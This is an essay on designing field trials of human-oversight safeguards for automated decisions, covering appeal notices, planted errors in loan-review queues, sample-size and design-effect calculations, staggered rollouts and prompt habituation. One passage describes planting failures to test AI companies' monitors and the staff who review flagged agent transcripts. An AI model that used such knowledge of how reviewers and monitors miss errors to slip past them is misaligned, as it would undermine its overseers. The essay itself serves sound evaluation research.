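A reversal on appeal shows that two decision-makers disagreed, but not that the second was right. In the experiments on human review, people seeing an AI's recommendation for the first time often failed to correct its mistakes. Reviewers might do better on appeal, because the applicant can point out the mistake and supply new evidence, or worse, if they work for the employer and see the original score before reading the file. None of the experiments tested review after a complaint, so they don't show which effect is stronger.

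Winning an appeal may not change anything either. Appeals Centre Europe says that platforms still do not consistently report whether they have carried out its decisions. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* (2026) lists this among five problem areas, along with how platforms tell users that they can go to a dispute body. The Centre takes an average of 65 days to decide. A platform can still restore a post after that long, though few people may want to read it, but an employer that rejected a job applicant has often hired someone else by then.

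The only direct evidence on job applicants concerns whether they can find a notice and an audit. None of these studies followed rejected applicants to see whether a notice led them to ask for an explanation, whether the explanation revealed a mistake, or how many appealed. Nor did any measure how accurate the fresh review was or whether anyone got an interview as a result. The studies also did not randomly vary the wording of notices sent to affected people, so they can't show whether a clearer notice would lead more people with a good case to appeal. Local Law 144 creates no appeal process, but an applicant who distrusts the tool can complain to the city or apply elsewhere.

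## How untested safeguards could be tested

An employer could test whether a clearer rejection notice leads to more corrected mistakes by randomly sending applicants one of two versions and counting the corrections that follow. Other gaps in the evidence could be tested just as readily. The field trials gave officials a score but never added a person to a system that had been deciding alone, and most experiments on human review recruited people who don't do such work for a living. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, and 20 of them used novices.

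An agency, a firm or a university could run any of these five designs:

| Design | Question | What to randomize | Behavioral outcome | Length | Chief obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors in a live queue | Do reviewers catch wrong recommendations in their daily work? | Which files carry an error, and which reviewers get a new safeguard | Errors fixed and correct outputs spoiled | One to four months | Making the errors realistic |
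| Staggered introduction | Does adding a reviewer to an automated system prevent wrong decisions? | The date on which each office starts | Overrides, and the share that were right | About a year | Too few offices |
| Factorial trial | Which part of a bundled measure works? | Each part separately, across reviewers or users | Errors fixed and correct outputs spoiled | A few weeks | Numbers needed to see whether the parts depend on each other |
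| Repeated prompts | Does attention to prompts fade, and what slows the decline? | Prompt designs, and the timing of test requests | Harmful and legitimate requests approved | Six months | Users who switch the prompts off |
| Appeal notices | Do clearer notices get mistakes corrected? | The notice each rejected applicant receives | Appeals filed, decisions reversed, interviews offered | Six months or more | Firms' reluctance to invite appeals |

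### Planted errors in a live queue

Airports have planted fake threats in screeners' real work for years. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, studied software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. At the European airport they examined, the software did this for 2.9% of bags. Screeners who suspected a threat pressed a button and learned immediately whether the object was fake. If it was, they had to examine the bag again with the fake object removed from the image.

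The invented bank could do the same with its credit score. For a random 3% of files, the software would reverse the score's recommendation and hold the officer's decision. It would then reveal the change, restore the real recommendation and ask the officer to decide again before anything reached the applicant. These files should stay on hold by default, so that a software crash delays a loan rather than sending a wrongful refusal.

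The bank also needs files whose recommendations it has verified as correct. Without them, a reviewer who rejects everything would look perfect, as Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. They score reviewers with d′, which measures how well someone tells errors from correct cases (and is unrelated to the effect size d). It converts the share of errors caught and the share of correct cases rejected into positions on a normal curve, then subtracts the second from the first. An officer who catches 50% of errors and rejects 5% of correct recommendations has a d′ of 1.64. One who catches 70% but rejects 15% has a d′ of 1.56, and so catches more errors only by rejecting more recommendations, right or wrong.

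With 100 planted errors and 100 clean cases, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25. The first officer's 95% interval would run from roughly 1.2 to 2.1, which is too wide to tell the two officers apart.

Planted errors have to look like real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images and judged that 34% contained a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found such flaws in 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of bags. A bank could largely avoid such flaws by reusing errors its score has produced in the past.

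Reviewers may catch even realistic planted errors more often than real ones, because planting makes errors more common and people find common targets more easily than rare ones. Screeners who did well on projected threats were also better at catching real prohibited items that testers carried through the checkpoint. But they caught only 79% of those items, a smaller share than of the projected threats. The share of planted errors caught is therefore better for comparing two procedures than for predicting how many real errors reviewers will miss.

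Judging an individual takes many planted test cases. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for anyone, and reaching that level took 214 cases per screener on average. A loan officer who handles 40 files a day would see 1.2 planted errors a day, so reaching 100 would take about four months.

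AI companies could use this design on the staff who check their internal AI agents. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report that outside testers have planted failures to test the automated monitors, but that nobody has run or published a comparable test of the human reviewers. Anthropic's staff review about 50 flagged transcripts a week. If five a week were planted, collecting 100 results would take 20 weeks.

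*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests an easier check that needs no planted errors, comparing how often a reviewer overrides the machine with how often the machine is wrong. A reviewer who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. But matching rates don't show that the reviewer is catching errors. If the score is wrong on 10% of files, an officer could override exactly 10% and choose only files the score got right.

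### How many cases a trial needs

Suppose the bank gives half of its officers a new warning and wants to know whether they catch more planted errors. A standard trial uses a two-sided test at the 5% level and aims for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. On the normal curve, these choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84, so the number needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

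That gives about 700 people per group for d = 0.15, the limit used in the experiments on persuasive and flattering chatbots. Halving the effect size quadruples the number needed.

For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of cases in which it happens. If the warning raises the share of planted errors caught from 20% to 25%, the standard deviation is about 0.42 and d is 0.05 / 0.42 = 0.12. The bank then needs about 1,100 planted errors in each group.

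That number assumes that each result is independent of the others, and results from the same officer are not. Some officers are careful and others are hurried, so 20 decisions by one person reveal less about officers in general than single decisions by 20 people. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases per reviewer, and ρ is the share of all variation that comes from differences between reviewers. With 20 planted errors per officer and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The bank needs 1,100 × 2.9 = 3,190 planted errors per group, which requires 160 officers per group.

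Planting more errors per officer helps little. With 100 each, the design effect is 10.9 and the bank still needs 120 officers per group. The number can't fall below 1,100 × 0.1 = 110, however many errors are planted. A bank with 60 loan officers therefore can't run this trial alone, but several banks could run it together.

A field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency shows that the correction matters in practice. The agency randomly chose which legal analysts would receive their cases from an algorithm instead of a manager (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026, *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*). The trial covered 1,405 cases but only 95 analysts, about 15 cases each. Without adjustment for case and analyst characteristics, the standard error of the effect on timely completion was 4.5 percentage points. If the cases had been independent, it would have been about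 2.7, so the design effect was close to three, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.13.

Adjusting for case complexity, analyst experience and other facts the agency knew beforehand cut the standard error to 2.6 points. Good records from before a trial can therefore improve precision as much as hundreds of extra cases would.

Researchers could also randomize files instead of officers, so that each officer handles some files with the warning and some without. Consistent differences between officers then mostly cancel out. This works for an on-screen message if seeing it on one file doesn't change how the officer treats the next, but not for training, because its effects carry over between files.

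### The smallest benefit worth having

Researchers can often work out the limit for an equivalence test from costs. Suppose the warning takes 30 seconds to read, which costs €0.25 per file at €30 an hour. The score is wrong on 10% of files, and catching an error is worth €50. The warning pays for itself when

0.1 × increase in share of errors caught × €50 = €0.25

which gives an increase of 0.05, or 5 percentage points. If the test shows that the effect is smaller than that, the warning isn't worth the time.

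To have an 80% chance of showing this when the true effect is zero, the bank needs about 17.1 / δ² independent results per group, where δ is the limit in standard deviations. With a catch rate of 20%, 5 points is 0.125 standard deviations, so the bank again needs about 1,100 per group. A trial of that size could detect a worthwhile benefit or rule one out, but a result in between could leave the question open.

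The calculation must also count correct recommendations that the warning leads officers to override wrongly. A 5-point gain in errors caught prevents five mistakes per 1,000 files. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, officers would cancel that gain by wrongly overriding another 0.6% of the 900 correct recommendations.

The limit depends on whose losses count. The €50 might be the bank's lost profit on a wrongly refused loan, while the applicant loses €500. Counting the applicant's €500 instead lowers the limit to half a point and requires a trial 100 times as large. A regulator may therefore reasonably keep a cheap safeguard against a costly mistake even though no affordable trial could show that the safeguard is useless. The regulator should still fix the limit before anyone sees the data, because otherwise a firm that dislikes a safeguard could choose a generous limit afterwards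 and declare the safeguard worthless.

### Staggered introduction before December 2027

Human oversight laws are based on the assumption that adding a reviewer to an automated system prevents wrong decisions. An organization can test this by introducing review in its offices at different times, in random order. At each stage, researchers compare the change in the rate of wrong decisions in offices that have started review with the change in offices still waiting. If wrongful refusals fall from 10% to 8% in offices with review and from 10% to 9% in those still waiting, review accounts for only one percentage point of the two-point drop.

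The EU's timetable leaves room for such a trial. The December 2027 deadline applies to firms that use or provide stand-alone high-risk systems, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). A bank with 16 offices could collect baseline data from January to March 2027, then introduce the new review in four offices at a time in April, June, August and October, so that every office has it before the deadline. After that, a bank with a newly introduced system cannot lawfully keep a comparison group without oversight, so baseline data not collected in 2027 will be hard to replace.

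Data protection law already limits fully automated lending decisions, so many banks have an officer sign off on them. These banks could compare their present procedure with the fuller review that Article 14 describes. The technical standards for complying with the Act are still being written, so a bank might test a procedure that the standards later change, but the people writing the standards would also have the test results to draw on.

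Measuring the outcome takes extra work because a bank doesn't see how refused applicants would have repaid. It could have a panel re-examine a random sample of files from every office, without telling the panel which offices had started. It could also lend to a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse, which costs money but lets the bank see directly whether they repay.

UW Health in Wisconsin has already introduced AI this way. In a 24-week trial, it gave 66 clinicians an AI note-writing tool in stages, in random order, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials, a website on research in routine health care. The site's guide to *Experimental Designs and Randomization Schemes* recommends this approach when an organization can't introduce something everywhere at once. If an organization can introduce a safeguard everywhere at once, keeping half of its offices on the old procedure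 throughout gives a simpler comparison, because researchers don't have to separate the safeguard's effect from other changes over time.

The main weakness is the small number of offices. If 16 offices handle 600 cases each and ρ is only 0.01, a plain comparison between offices has a design effect of about 7, so the 9,600 cases provide about as much information as 1,370 independent ones. Comparing each office with its own past recovers some of the lost precision.

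Trials that measure harm need to be even larger. ReachMD reports on a randomized trial of an AI support tool in 16 Kenyan clinics with more than 9,600 patients. Clinicians made better decisions with the tool, but treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with AI support and 2.0% without it. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 10,800 patients per group, even if patients' outcomes were independent. A trial of human review could establish its effect on decisions long before it could show one on rare harms.

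### Separating bundled measures

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested an accuracy figure and a traffic-light rating together, so it could not show which of the two helped physicians. A factorial trial could separate their effects by giving some physicians both, some only the figure, some only the rating, and some neither.

With the 72 physicians split into four groups of 18, researchers could still use all 72 to estimate the average effect of the traffic light and that of the accuracy figure. Thirty-six physicians would see the traffic light and 36 would not, and half of each 36 would also see the accuracy figure. With 36 physicians on each side of a comparison, researchers could reliably detect only effects of about 0.66 or larger, which is no worse than in the original trial.

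A study needs many more people to test whether the parts change each other's effects, as the traffic light and the accuracy figure might. Detecting such an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size, and 16 times as many if the interaction is half as large.

The Peruvian agency's trial crossed two measures in this way. It varied whether managers or an algorithm assigned cases, and it randomly displayed suggested completion dates on some of them. The dates raised timely completion by about 4 points, mainly for cases assigned by managers, while algorithmic assignment lowered it by about 5. Both estimates are uncertain, but a trial that tested the two measures only in combination could have found almost no change and missed both effects.

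This design would suit Article 14's requirements. A bank could separately vary whether officers see an explanation, whether they get a reminder about automation bias and whether they must decide before seeing the score. The design could also test the intent disclosure that halved a chatbot's persuasive effect, since that disclosure had several parts too.

### Prompts over several months

A short experiment can't show whether people still read an approval prompt after six months of using it. A software firm could randomly assign its users to different designs, such as a prompt for every action or one only for risky actions, and follow them for half a year. At a random point, each user would receive a test request to approve a plainly harmful action, such as deleting a shared folder. The software would block the action even if the user approved it.

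If the firm randomly assigns the test to a user's 10th, 100th or 1,000th prompt, the groups will start out alike, and a lower rejection rate at the 1,000th prompt will reflect exposure. Without random assignment, the rate might be lower only because people who click quickly reach 1,000 prompts sooner. Detecting a fall in rejections from 20% to 15% would take about 900 users at each point. A study that follows a single group can't separate the effects of software updates from habituation, but here users with different designs would receive the same updates.

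Many users will switch the prompts off or leave before their test arrives. Dropping them from the analysis would leave the most patient users and make the prompts look better than they are. The firm should count everyone in the group it first assigned them to, and count a test request that runs without a prompt as approved.

The Peruvian trial shows how hard this can be. Ferreira and Cermeño León analyzed cases by original assignment, even though the agency later moved about 6% of them to other analysts. The agency had also canceled whole lists of cases, seven of 46 in the managers' group and two of 58 in the algorithm's. The groups still looked similar on the characteristics the researchers could check, but no analysis can determine what would have happened to the canceled lists.

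The same months could be used to test whether people lose the skill to work without AI. Gan and Gan cite an observational study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. The study couldn't separate lost skill from changes in patients or effort. A trial could do so by randomly assigning some reviewers to practice regularly without the AI, then testing all reviewers without it. The trial would need to space the tests months apart or pool results from many reviewers, because one person's score on 100 errors and 100 clean cases is too imprecise to show a small decline.

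### Notices that the law already requires

Now that the EU's disclosure duty applies, a firm there can no longer create a control group that doesn't know it is talking to an AI. Researchers can still compare the required notice with fuller disclosures. A bank might show a third of its customers only the required notice, add reminders during the chat for another third, and add a sentence to the notice for the rest stating that the chatbot's task is to sell insurance. The bank would record purchases and cancellations in each group.

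This comparison measures the effect of the additions but not of the basic notice. A trial in a place that doesn't require the notice could measure that effect, although people there may be less used to seeing one. In a trial of crisis referrals, every group should receive a referral. An operator could give some users a telephone number and others a button that connects them directly, then count how many in each group reach a counselor.

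Appeal notices are easy to vary because every rejected applicant already receives one. An employer could send half of its rejected applicants the minimum notice the law requires and the other half a version that names the facts behind the decision and links to a short appeal form. The reviewers who handle appeals shouldn't know which version an applicant received.

The employer should count corrected decisions per 1,000 rejected applicants, not per appeal. Suppose the standard notice leads to 20 appeals and eight reversals per 1,000 rejections, and the clearer one leads to 60 appeals and 15 reversals. The share of appeals that succeed falls from 40% to 25%, yet nearly twice as many people get a decision reversed. Detecting that increase in reversals would take about 3,600 rejected applicants per group. To learn how many mistakes remain, the employer would also have to re-examine a random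 sample of rejections that nobody appealed.

### Consent, deception and control of the data

Planted errors deceive staff only about when the errors occur. The airport's screeners knew that the software monitored their performance, and a bank could tell its officers the same before a trial starts. It should also promise not to discipline anyone for missing a few planted errors. The drawback of telling staff is that people may behave differently when they suspect a test, as Pistillo and colleagues note. Spreading a few planted errors over several months should weaken that effect without keeping the testing secret.

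Applicants and customers are different, because asking each of them for consent could reveal what the trial is about. An ethics committee might accept a general notice instead if everyone receives at least the protection the law requires and no planted error can affect a real decision. It should be much less willing to accept one if the trial withholds protection from people in danger or exposes them to a manipulative chatbot. Such trials need individual consent, a full explanation afterwards and someone outside the firm who can stop them.

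Regulators have experience with much of this. Peru's agency randomized its own staff's work. Pistillo and colleagues point out that American security officials project fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray images, and that clinical laboratories face sanctions unless they process, alongside real patients' samples, some whose known results are withheld from them. According to Pi and colleagues, the UK's competition authority used behavioral experiments to study how default settings shape people's choices when it investigated Apple and Google. The European Commission's rulemaking guidelines call for behavioral evidence when officials analyze a problem and compare options.

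Access to data is the harder problem, because the firms best able to run these trials also control the records and may not like the results. Pistillo and colleagues say that redactions hid most of the decisive evidence in the most extensive independent assessment so far of AI companies' internal use of AI, and that a planned check of how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway. A regulator could accept a firm's evidence only if the firm gave an independent team access to its data. That team would hold the random assignments, receive the raw logs and publish the result whatever it was, following a plan registered before the trial.

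Public records can reduce researchers' dependence on firms. In Peru, the researchers collected appeal outcomes from the agency's online portal instead of its internal files. They had also planned to count corrections to analysts' drafts but could not. A short pilot before a trial would show whether a firm's software records what the trial needs, such as the reviewer's first answer and the time of each override.
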